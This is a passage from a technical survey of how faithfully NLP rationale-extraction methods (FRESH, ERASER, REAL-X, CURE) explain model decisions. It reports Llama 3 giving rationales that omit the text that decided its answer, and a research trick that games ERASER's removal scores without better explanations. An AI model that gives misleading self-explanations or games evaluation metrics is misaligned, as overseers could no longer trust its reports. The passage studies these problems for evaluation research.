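A selection can mislead even when the selector isn't using a code to pass the answer to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and selects the word "disappointed". Given that word, the predictor labels the review negative, as anyone would expect. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer, and the rationale doesn't show this.

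A selector whose choice of text gives away the answer has been called a dominant selector. This can arise when a model is trained on people's highlights, because people avoid marking words such as "Iran" even if those words predict the label. A user who wants to dispute the decision would then argue about the wrong word.

Selecting whole sentences does not prevent this. If a FEVER claim contains "did not", a selector could infer "refuted" from the claim alone and then choose the sentence most likely to make the predictor output that label. That sentence might even be the one annotators marked as evidence.

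### FRESH: a predictor trained on its own

Jain and colleagues designed FRESH mainly to avoid the instability of joint training, but separating the two networks also affects signalling. The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier, the support model, on the full texts and their labels. Use its attention weights or gradients to give every word an attribution score.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring individual words or the unbroken span with the highest total score.
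3. Train a new BERT classifier, the predictor, only on the extracted text.

The attribution scores don't need to describe the support model faithfully, because the support model does not produce the final answer.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, none of them for NLI or FEVER. The table shows F1 in percent for the best version of each method. To make the comparison fair, Jain and colleagues also used BERT networks in Lei and colleagues' older design.

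| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 20% | 90 | 74 | 81 |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 68 | 64 | 67 |

FRESH's scores also varied much less across training runs. On the film-review sentences, they ranged from 80% to 82%, while the jointly trained model's ranged from 47% to 84%.

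In FRESH, the selector is not trained on the predictor's errors, so the two networks cannot learn a shared code. The selector keeps a fixed share of each text, so the proportion it keeps cannot give away the answer. The predictor also receives a snippet instead of a full-length text with gaps, which hides most information about where the selected words were in the text.

Accidental signals remain, however, because the support model has learned the labels and read the full text. If its attention happens to fall on commas in supported examples and on full stops in refuted ones, the new predictor can learn that pattern from its training data. *Don't be fooled* (2023) gives the same warning about evaluations that retrain a model on altered inputs, since the retrained model can learn labels from the locations of the removed text.

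Jacovi and Goldberg included FRESH in their tests. They could not get Lei and colleagues' method to train successfully on the newsgroup posts. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers that predicted each system's decisions from its mask alone, or from counts of punctuation, capital letters and tokens in the selected text.

| Dataset | Chance | Mask: Lei and colleagues | Mask: FRESH | Counts: full text | Counts: Lei and colleagues | Counts: FRESH |
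|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 25 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
| Film reviews | 50 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Electronics reviews | 50 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5 | – | 11.1 | 8.9 | – | 12.5 |

The counts were 1 to 4 points more informative for text selected by FRESH than for the full text, compared with 4 to 7 points for the jointly trained method. Separate training therefore seems to weaken these signals without removing them.

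The dominant selector problem also remains, because the support model's own decision shapes its attribution scores. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot explain why it selects a particular rationale.

People can provide another check because they have not learned any code from a model's selections. When Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 100 film reviews from FRESH's unbroken spans, the workers were right for 92%, compared with 84% for random spans. On MultiRC, FRESH's predictor nearly matched the full-text model, but people were right only 69% of the time with FRESH's spans, compared with 65% for random spans and 87% for the human rationales.

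### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the idea precise. Let v be a set of units, such as one particular sentence, and let x_v be the text in it. Let E_v be 1 if the method selects exactly v, and 0 otherwise. With y for the label, an explanation method encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

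y depends on E_v, given x_v

The fact that a piece of text was selected is stronger evidence of the label than the text itself. Under the code described earlier, the selector's choice to keep a comma reveals the label, even though a comma in a passage is not evidence for or against a claim.

The definition also covers rationales that look sensible. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short texts such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each ending either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked it to judge the opinion of the film and list every word on which it had based its selection. It selected "hollow" when the text ended with "that is it" and "resplendent" when the text ended with the instruction. For more than 70% of the texts, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which determines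 which adjective that is. A reader of these rationales would wrongly conclude that the ending did not matter.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) distinguishes two things a selection can give away. "Label leakage" means the selection reveals the label, and "feature leakage" means it reveals the content of unselected input, such as the ending of Llama 3's texts.

Puli and colleagues turned the definition into a score, STRIPE-X:

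STRIPE-X = (average log-probability of the label, given only the content of the selected text) − α × (extra information about the label from the fact of selection)

With α set to 20, even a little encoding lowers the score substantially. For two equally common labels, a method that never encodes scores at least −0.69, the score for guessing. Llama 3's selections scored −2.78. Trained models estimate both terms of the score, so bad estimates can make it wrong.

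### Does scoring each sentence alone prevent signalling?

Glockner and colleagues' one-sentence model scores each sentence separately, which rules out the code based on the first two sentences of a passage. Evidence in a third sentence cannot affect the scores of the first two, so it cannot determine which of them scores higher.

A default-class code is still possible. In this invented example, the marriage sentence comes in two versions, while the sentence about Crawford's older children stays the same. Each cell gives the logits for "supported" and "refuted". The model selects the sentence with the highest single logit.

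| Marriage sentence | Its logits | Logits for the sentence about the children | Selected sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crawford married four times" | 3.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | marriages | supported |
| "Crawford married three times" | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 1.0 | children | refuted |

Both answers are correct. But when the answer is "refuted", the model presents a sentence about the children, which would read the same if the claim were true. The model selects that sentence only because no sentence supports the claim.

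This counts as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition. If both versions are equally common, the content of the sentence about the children gives even odds on the label, but the model's selection of it makes "refuted" certain. The marriage sentence determines the label by its content, so the average log-probability from content alone is −0.35. The selection adds an average of 0.35 nats of information, so STRIPE-X is −0.35 − 20 × 0.35 ≈ −7.3. Always selecting the marriage sentence would score 0.

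Training discourages this outcome, because confidently labelling "Crawford married three times" as refuting the claim would lower the loss. Even so, the model seemed to do something similar on MultiRC, answering "false" whenever it found no support. Scoring sentences separately prevents the model from using its choice of sentence as an arbitrary code for the answer, but a sentence shown with the model's default answer may not be evidence for that answer.

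### Removing the predictor's access to the code

Jethani and colleagues also propose a training method, REAL-X, in which the predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, as EVAL-X does. The selector is then trained to choose text or pixels that are informative to this predictor. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X was still 86.7% accurate when given REAL-X's selections. The drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible selection, and a passage has far more possible selections of words than of sentences.

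REAL-X's selections can still leave out the input that determined them. Puli and colleagues tested it on images in which a colour on the left determined which of two animal pictures on the right gave the label. When REAL-X could keep only one of four patches, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. A tight limit on how much can be selected can therefore cause encoding even when the predictor has not learned a code.

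More recent work changes what replaces the unselected input. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, point out that a blank can give information to the predictor. Suppose the temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. The selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The temperature then looks unimportant on warm days, although it matters every day.

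Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a feature can be hidden at least as often as its most common setting occurs, which is half the time for an even split. In their simulations of an even split, L2X marked the feature as important in about 58% of cases and INVASE, another jointly trained method, in about 51%. Their own method fills the gaps with values drawn at random from the data, which makes it hard for the predictor to detect what is missing. In the median run, their method marked the feature as important in every case.

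These experiments used tables of numbers, images and genetic data, not text. The idea would probably work better for sentences than for words, because a sentence borrowed from another article is still grammatical, while random words inside a sentence break its grammar and let the predictor detect where the gaps are.

### Predict first, then select and verify

In Jacovi and Goldberg's proposed predict-select-verify method, a model first answers using the full context. A selector then looks for text that supports this answer, and the program verifies that the same model gives the same answer from the selected text alone. Because the selection happens after the model answers, it cannot influence the answer or reduce accuracy. Select-then-predict models often make more errors than full-context ones, and FRESH made 90% more on the film-review sentences.

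This approach supports only the weaker claim that the rationale is enough to produce the answer. The model may have reached that answer from other text. The verification is also easy to pass. Feng, Wallace and colleagues cut a hypothesis down to "dancing" and an SNLI model still predicted "contradiction", so that model would have passed. Jacovi and Goldberg train their model on randomly highlighted texts as well as full ones, which should make its answers to fragments more sensible, but they accept that many selections will pass without being informative.

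To find informative text, Jacovi and Goldberg ask why the model chose one label over another. The user marks text that seems to support a different label. If the model predicts that label from the marked text alone, the program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original label. In one case, BERT classified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it chose business. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline restored the original label. Jacovi and Goldberg give only examples, so it is unclear how much the method helps users.

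For the Crawford claim, someone who expected "refuted" might mark the words "Her first three marriages ended in divorce". If the model also answered "refuted" from those words alone, the program could try adding other sentences. It can test every combination of five sentences, but an exhaustive search over individual words is feasible only if adding very few words is enough.

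## The ERASER benchmark and tests that remove text

The removal tests for sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from the ERASER benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues built it because research groups were using different datasets and measures, which made their results hard to compare. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still describes the two scores as widely adopted.

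### Seven datasets

ERASER puts seven existing datasets into one format. In all of them, people marked the text that supports the correct label.

| Dataset | Task | Tokens per document | Tokens per marked piece | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a medical treatment changed an outcome | 4,761 | 39.3 | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 110.2 | 0.618 |
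| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive | 774 | 7.7 | 0.712 |
| FEVER | Verify a claim | 327 | 31.3 | 0.854 |
| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a question | 303 | 21.5 | 0.728 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question that needs common sense | 28 | 7.4 | 0.619 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 16 | 1.8 | 0.743 |

Annotators marked whole sentences in FEVER and MultiRC, phrases in the film reviews, and words in e-SNLI and CoS-E. ERASER's version of FEVER leaves out claims whose evidence comes from more than one document.

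Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. DeYoung and colleagues obtained the figures for FEVER and e-SNLI in different ways, so the higher figure for FEVER does not necessarily mean that people agree more about its sentences than about e-SNLI's words. For FEVER, members of their team annotated 24 documents and compared the results with the existing annotations. For e-SNLI, they compared each of three workers with the majority vote on 9,807 pairs. Each worker's own vote counts towards that majority, which raises the score. For example, if two of the three workers mark a word, two thirds of the workers agree with the majority, but only one of the three pairs of workers agrees with each other.

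### Overlap scores and the length of a sentence

ERASER has two main scores for comparing a selected rationale with a human one. Token F1 combines precision and recall over individual tokens. The other is an F1 score based on matching pieces of text. A selected piece matches a human piece if their intersection over union (IOU), the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one, is above 0.5.

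Suppose the human rationale is "Crawford married four times". Selecting "married four times" gives an IOU of 0.75, which counts as a match. Selecting "married four" gives an IOU of exactly 0.5, which does not count as a match, although the token F1 is 0.67.

Most FEVER evidence is much longer. If a system selects only the two decisive words of a 31-token sentence, its token F1 is 0.12, because recall is 2/31. A word-level system will therefore score badly on FEVER even when it finds the right words.

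Length also affects the penalty for a wrong sentence. A system that selects the correct 30-token sentence and a wrong one of 10 tokens has a token F1 of 0.86. If the wrong sentence has 60 tokens, the score drops to 0.50. Counting sentences instead of tokens would give an F1 of 0.67 in both cases.

DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to evaluate methods that give every token an attribution score. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs, so nobody has to decide how many tokens to highlight.

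### Averaging over five amounts of text

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can only be calculated for a specific set of selected tokens, and the scores depend on how many are selected. DeYoung and colleagues therefore rank the tokens by attribution score and select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They calculate the change in the model's confidence for each selection and call the average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

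Selections of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a 300-token FEVER passage contain 3, 15, 30, 60 and 150 tokens. If removing each selection in turn lowers the model's confidence by a hypothetical 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.48, the average comprehensiveness is 0.23.

Because e-SNLI examples are short, the three smallest percentages select about two tokens at most. Few people could label a pair of sentences from two words, so sufficiency scores on e-SNLI are bound to look worse than on FEVER. Removing half of a text will lower a model's confidence under almost any ranking of the tokens, so ERASER includes random rankings for comparison.

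### Baselines on FEVER and e-SNLI

DeYoung and colleagues tested two designs for select-then-predict models. One was Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's jointly trained model, which they trained both with and without human rationales. The other was a pipeline of two separately trained BERT models, which selected a sentence on FEVER and individual tokens on e-SNLI.

| Model | FEVER: label F1 | FEVER: token F1 | e-SNLI: label F1 | e-SNLI: token F1 |
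|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained, labels only | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.903 | 0.379 |
| Jointly trained, with human rationales | 0.719 | 0.234 | 0.917 | 0.692 |
| BERT pipeline, with human rationales | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.733 | 0.701 |

The pipeline's token F1 of 0.812 on FEVER is far above the jointly trained model's, but the comparison is uneven. The jointly trained model used older word representations instead of BERT on FEVER because computing power was limited. It also selected individual tokens, which lowers token F1 when the human rationale is a whole sentence. When trained without human rationales, it found none of the annotated evidence but still had a label F1 of 0.718, possibly because FEVER claims contain clues to their labels.

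On e-SNLI, the two models trained on human rationales matched the human highlights about equally well, but their label scores differed by 18 points. This gap may be because the pipeline's predictor was trained on human highlights and then given the selector's less accurate ones.

The second set of baselines consists of attribution scores for a full-context model that combines BERT with an LSTM. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are averages over the five selections.

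| Dataset | Method | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER | Gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| FEVER | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| FEVER | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
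| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did. On FEVER, attention scores did no better than random ones on sufficiency and barely better on comprehensiveness. LIME scored best throughout, including a comprehensiveness of 0.437 on e-SNLI.

LIME has an advantage in removal tests because it computes its own scores by removing words, so the test largely repeats its procedure. Another method could describe the model's internal processing more accurately and still do worse on the test, though LIME's advantage doesn't make its scores wrong.

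### Redundant evidence

Two sentences in the Crawford passage each prove the claim about her four marriages. Suppose a classifier relies on the first, "Crawford married four times", and falls back on the second, about her divorces, only if the first is missing. Its confidence in "supported" might be:

| Text given to the classifier | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.90 |
| Passage without the first sentence | 0.88 |
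| Passage without the second sentence | 0.90 |
| Passage without either sentence | 0.30 |
| First sentence only | 0.88 |
| Second sentence only | 0.88 |

Comprehensiveness barely distinguishes the sentence the classifier used from the one it ignored, and sufficiency doesn't distinguish them at all. Showing that the passage mattered requires removing both sentences.

Averaging over larger selections helps somewhat, since the later ones may include both sentences, but redundancy still limits the score. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two small artificial models. Each has four input features, all present, and outputs 1. The first model adds 0.7 if at least one of features 1 and 2 is present, and 0.3 if at least one of features 3 and 4 is present. The second model adds the same amounts only if both features in a pair are present.

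The test removes the features one at a time, in the best possible order, and records the total fall in output after each step:

| Model | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.600 |
| Both features are necessary | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.925 |

No explanation of the first model can score above 0.6, however accurate it is. Trained models also differ in their maximum scores. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

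Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Finding those values exactly requires trying every order of removal, so they use an approximate search, which took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens. Across five datasets, including SNLI, rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. It had less effect on the ranking of attribution methods for a single model. They found eleven published studies that had compared unscaled scores between models.

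Another remedy is to recalculate the attribution scores during the test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask the highest-scoring tokens, rescore the remaining text, and repeat until nothing is left. In the Crawford passage, the second sentence would gain importance once the first was masked, and would be masked in the next round. A method therefore gets credit for finding both pieces of evidence, but the test still doesn't show which one the model originally used.

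### Bad scores for human rationales

Researchers often treat human rationales as the standard a system should match. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, evaluated these rationales with the removal tests on six datasets, including FEVER and e-SNLI, and four kinds of model. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, yet on five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models.

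Sometimes the annotation was at fault. One FEVER claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale included the release date but not the album's title, which was in the previous sentence. When RoBERTa was given only the rationale, its confidence fell by 0.995, to almost zero. This drop was reasonable, since the text no longer identified the album.

In an e-SNLI example, the premise said that a man "sits on a couch" and the hypothesis that he was "laying down on the couch". Human annotators highlighted the conflicting words, but when the model was given only those words, its confidence fell by 0.998. Carton and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's failure to learn the expected rule that sitting and lying down exclude each other. The fragment may also have been too unlike a normal sentence for the model to handle well.

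The third kind of fault is in the score itself. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty input. The empty rationale therefore scored as almost perfectly sufficient and had a comprehensiveness of zero.

To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measure how far the model's confidence falls when they remove the entire input, and express the other scores relative to that fall. Suppose a FEVER model is 0.90 confident in every correct answer, but with no text assigns 0.70 to "supported" and 0.30 to "refuted". If removing the evidence returns the model's confidence to these values, comprehensiveness is 0.20 for a supported claim and 0.60 for a refuted one. Dividing each by the fall for an empty input gives 1 in both cases.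 In the actual FEVER results, comprehensiveness was higher for refuted claims than for supported ones, and the correction removed most of the difference.

Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on human rationales alone. On e-SNLI, a model trained on full sentences was less accurate when given only the highlighted words, but one trained on highlighted words was more accurate than the full-text model. Part of this gain may come from the annotation rules, which make the position of the highlights a clue to the label.

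In their last test, they delete random words from the rationale and track both scores. For film reviews, sufficiency stayed good through many deletions while comprehensiveness fell quickly, as expected if the rationale contained several independent pieces of evidence. For e-SNLI, sufficiency worsened quickly and comprehensiveness fell slowly. Many e-SNLI highlights seem to work only in combination, like "sits" and "laying", so returning one of them to the surrounding text does little to restore the prediction.

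### Better scores from the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model can get much better removal scores without any improvement in its explanations. Their trick relies on the fact that a text with words missing is easy to recognise. They trained an additional BERT classifier to tell apart complete inputs, rationales on their own and inputs without their rationale. For incomplete inputs, it also identified the label that the original model had predicted. The combined system then worked as follows:

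1. For a complete input, return the original model's answer.
2. For a rationale on its own, give the predicted label a probability of 1.
3. For an input without its rationale, give that label a probability of 0.

If the original confidence is 0.90, comprehensiveness becomes 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 and sufficiency becomes 0.90 − 1 = −0.10. These are the best possible scores at that confidence. Users would submit only complete inputs, and on those the predictions and highlights stay the same as long as the additional classifier recognises the input correctly.

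The table below shows results on FEVER with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but in the table, lower values are still better.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 → 0.91 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 90.7 → 90.0 |
| Random | 0.04 → 0.91 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 90.7 → 90.0 |

The small loss in label F1 probably comes from complete passages that the additional classifier wrongly labeled incomplete. On film reviews, label F1 did not change. Random highlights with the trick scored far better than LIME without it.

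Nobody is likely to use such a system by accident, but the experiment shows that the scores can depend entirely on how a model treats inputs that never occur in normal use. Two models trained without any attempt to manipulate the scores could also treat fragments differently, and the one with the better scores would not necessarily have the better explanations.

Hsia and colleagues also misled EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on randomly masked inputs to detect rationales that encode the answer. For each film review, Hsia's team selected the words most typical of the predicted label in the training data, using nothing from the model except that label. Given ten words per review, EVAL-X predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. The selected words may well be good evidence for the label, but the method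 did not test whether the model had used them.

### Does deletion leave text that the model cannot handle?

Deleting "married" and "four" from "Crawford married four times" leaves "Crawford times", which is ungrammatical. Deleting the whole sentence leaves a shorter passage of complete sentences, where at worst a later "she" has nobody to refer to. The difference is greater in a sufficiency test, because a single evidence sentence is still normal English on its own, while the top 5% of a passage's tokens may be a string of unconnected words.

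Removing words from an input can lower a model's confidence either because the evidence is missing or because the input is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to scores that mix the two effects. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on inputs with most of their words missing, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as the random seed used in training. Readers of an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

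To measure the effect, Hase and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary inputs together with copies that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but made the models much more accurate on incomplete inputs. They then searched for the rationales with the best scores. The table gives the results in percentage points of confidence. On FEVER, they never removed words from the claim.

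| Dataset and score | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency (lower is better) | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| SNLI, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| FEVER, sufficiency (lower is better) | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 37.7 | 24.1 |

On SNLI, the search could find fragments that made ordinary BERT slightly more confident than the full sentences did. After BERT was trained on masked inputs, even the best fragments left it 14 points less confident than the full sentences did. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that SNLI models are overconfident about hypotheses of one or two words. On FEVER, the same training reduced comprehensiveness by more than a third. Unfamiliar inputs probably inflated the original score, although the training may also have taught the model to use the remaining evidence better.

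Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found less cause for concern with text. They added increasing amounts of random noise to reasonably good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On images, plain removal sometimes produced nearly the reverse of that ranking. On two text datasets, SST-2 film-review sentences and BoolQ, its ranking was almost always correct. Text models also lost less accuracy when input was removed. With 10% removed, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 42%, while an LSTM's on SST-2 fell only from 82% to 80%.

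These findings are compatible, because a score can rank explanations correctly even if it is too high for all of them. It is also easier to distinguish an explanation from a noisier copy of itself than to compare two good methods. The text models were small, and neither dataset involves NLI or fact verification.

Rankings may be less stable for language models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared four ways of removing important words, including deleting them, substituting a meaningless token and having another model write natural replacements. The ranking of attribution methods changed significantly depending on how the words were removed. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) also warns against comparisons between models. It found that removing words moves a model's internal representations outside their normal range, and that removing important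 words one after another can resemble an adversarial attack.

All this evidence concerns words or tokens. Even on FEVER, Hase and colleagues removed scattered tokens, not whole sentences. Deleting whole sentences would probably cause fewer problems, but none of these studies ran a proper test, which would compare deleting sentences with deleting the same number of scattered words from the same passages.

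### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to include masked inputs when training the model that people will actually use. Madsen and colleagues mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch. They then run a statistical test on the model's internal representations to check whether masked inputs are still out of distribution. With this training, attribution methods that work by masking words became consistently more faithful. An older approach trains a new model after each removal, but its results describe the new model rather than the original.

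*Noiser* (2025) uses a softer form of removal that keeps every word in place but randomly masks part of its numerical representation, in proportion to the word's attribution score. The test therefore takes account of score differences among selected words, which ordinary removal ignores. However, a partly masked representation, like text with words removed, is not normal input.

Any comparison between words and sentences must also account for the amount of text removed, because deleting a 30-word sentence usually affects a model's prediction more than deleting a three-word highlight. Sun's 2026 thesis still uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but counts how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring confidence. It allows every explanation method the same number of distinct tokens for a given input and adds a random baseline of the same size. This removes the advantage sentences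 have from their length, but deleting thirty scattered words still damages a passage's grammar more than deleting one 30-word sentence.

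## Selecting sentences and words together in CURE

The systems described so far select either sentences or words. *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) introduced CURE, which selects both. It gives post-hoc explanations for multi-hop claims, which require combining several pieces of evidence, often from different articles.

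### Irrelevant words and irrelevant sentences

Si and colleagues illustrate the problem with a claim from a dataset called HoVer. The claim is that an unnamed organism and Panax are both plant genera, and that the gulf named after the organism is part of the Port McArthur Tidal Wetlands System. The organism is Carpentaria, a palm. The verification model receives five sentences, summarised here:

| | Content | Labelled as evidence? |
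|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wetlands are a 994 km tract on the south-west coast of the Gulf of Carpentaria | yes |
| 2 | The wetlands lie opposite the Sir Edward Pellew Islands | no |
| 3 | Panax is a genus in the ivy family | yes |
| 4 | Carpentaria is a palm genus with one species | yes |
| 5 | The Sir Edward Pellew Islands are in the south-west corner of the Gulf of Carpentaria | no |

A sentence-level rationale that includes sentence 1 also includes the length of the wetlands, which is irrelevant to the claim. VMASK, a 2020 method that learns word masks, selects individual words, but it picked words from all five sentences, including the two not labelled as evidence. Si and colleagues want the "right tokens" from the "right sentences", meaning only the relevant words of sentences 1, 3 and 4.

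However, sentences 2 and 5 together also show that the wetlands are on the Gulf of Carpentaria. A model could have used them instead of sentence 1, and an accurate explanation of that model would have to include them.

### Two masks over a frozen model

CURE starts with an ordinary verification model. RoBERTa reads each sentence together with the claim, extra layers pass information between the sentences, and a final component combines the results into a label. Si and colleagues train this model and then freeze its parameters.

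CURE then trains two small networks that take the frozen model's internal representations as input. One scores every token of the evidence from 0 to 1, and the other scores every sentence the same way. Each network produces a mask at several layers of the model, and CURE multiplies these masks, so a token or sentence is kept only if the masks at all of those layers keep it.

As with Gumbel-Softmax sampling, the masks must change gradually during training. CURE uses a variant called the Hard Concrete distribution, which can also produce exact zeros and ones. It draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. At test time, CURE keeps everything that scores above a threshold.

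The final rationale is the intersection of the two masks. With mᵢ for the mask value of sentence i and zᵢⱼ for that of its token j,

token j of sentence i is kept if mᵢ × zᵢⱼ = 1

If the sentence mask for the wetlands claim is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), the program removes every word of sentences 2 and 5, even words the token mask would have kept. It also cuts the links to the removed sentences and blocks their contribution to the final label. It never masks the claim.

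Freezing the model prevents the shared codes that joint training can produce. But the two small networks take representations of the whole input, so their selections can still depend on text that the rationale leaves out. As in the removal tests, the model also has to process sentences with gaps, which it was not trained on.

### Five training losses

The two small networks learn by minimising a weighted sum:

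total loss = λ₁L_F + λ₂L_C + λ₃L_SS + λ₄L_ST + λ₅L₀

For HoVer, the weights λ₁ to λ₅ were 1, 0.1, 1, 0.15 and 0.2.

The fidelity loss, L_F, keeps the model's output stable. With f(G) for the logits from the full input G and f(G_R) for those from the rationale, it is the distance between the two:

L_F = ‖f(G) − f(G_R)‖₂

If the full input gives logits of 2.0 and 0.5 and the rationale gives 1.8 and 0.7, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

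The consistency loss, L_C, pushes the two masks to favour the same sentences. The program adds up the token scores in each sentence and converts the totals into weights with a softmax, which gives a distribution P(z) over sentences. A softmax over the sentence scores gives another distribution, P(m). With M for the average of the two,

L_C = ½ KL(P(z), M) + ½ KL(P(m), M)

Taken as printed, this formula has a side effect. A sentence score cannot exceed 1, while the token scores in a sentence can add up to ten or more. Suppose there are two sentences, and the sentence scores are 1 for the relevant one and 0 for the irrelevant one:

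| Total token score: relevant / irrelevant sentence | L_C |
|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.03 |
| 0 / 10 | 0.37 |

The loss strongly discourages selecting all the words from the wrong sentence. But it is slightly lower for selecting ten words from each sentence than for the ideal selection in the top row, so CURE needs its other losses to remove the irrelevant words.

The sentence-label loss, L_SS, is the cross-entropy between the sentence mask and the gold rationale. For the wetlands claim, it trains the mask towards (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

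Word annotations are expensive to collect, so the token loss, L_ST, uses attribution scores instead. These come from integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank input to the real text. L_ST is the KL divergence between CURE's token scores and these attribution scores, calculated within each sentence and summed over sentences. It therefore affects which words CURE prefers within a sentence, but gives no direct information about which sentences matter.

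The sparsity loss, L₀, is the sum of all token scores and keeps the rationale short. Without it, CURE could reduce the fidelity loss to zero by keeping the entire input.

### HoVer, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop

Si and colleagues tested CURE on three datasets. The largest is *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), which has about 26,000 claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers turned question-answer pairs into claims that draw on two articles, then made some claims harder by replacing a name with a description from another article. For example, they replaced "Patrick Carpentier" with a description of him as the rookie of the year in the 1997 CART season. *HoVer* has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", because annotators could not reliably separate refuted claims from those with too little evidence.

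PolitiHop, from *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020), is much smaller. It has 500 claims that PolitiFact had checked, each labelled true, half-true or false. Annotators marked the evidence sentences in the accompanying articles, but their agreement on sentences was low, with a kappa of 0.437.

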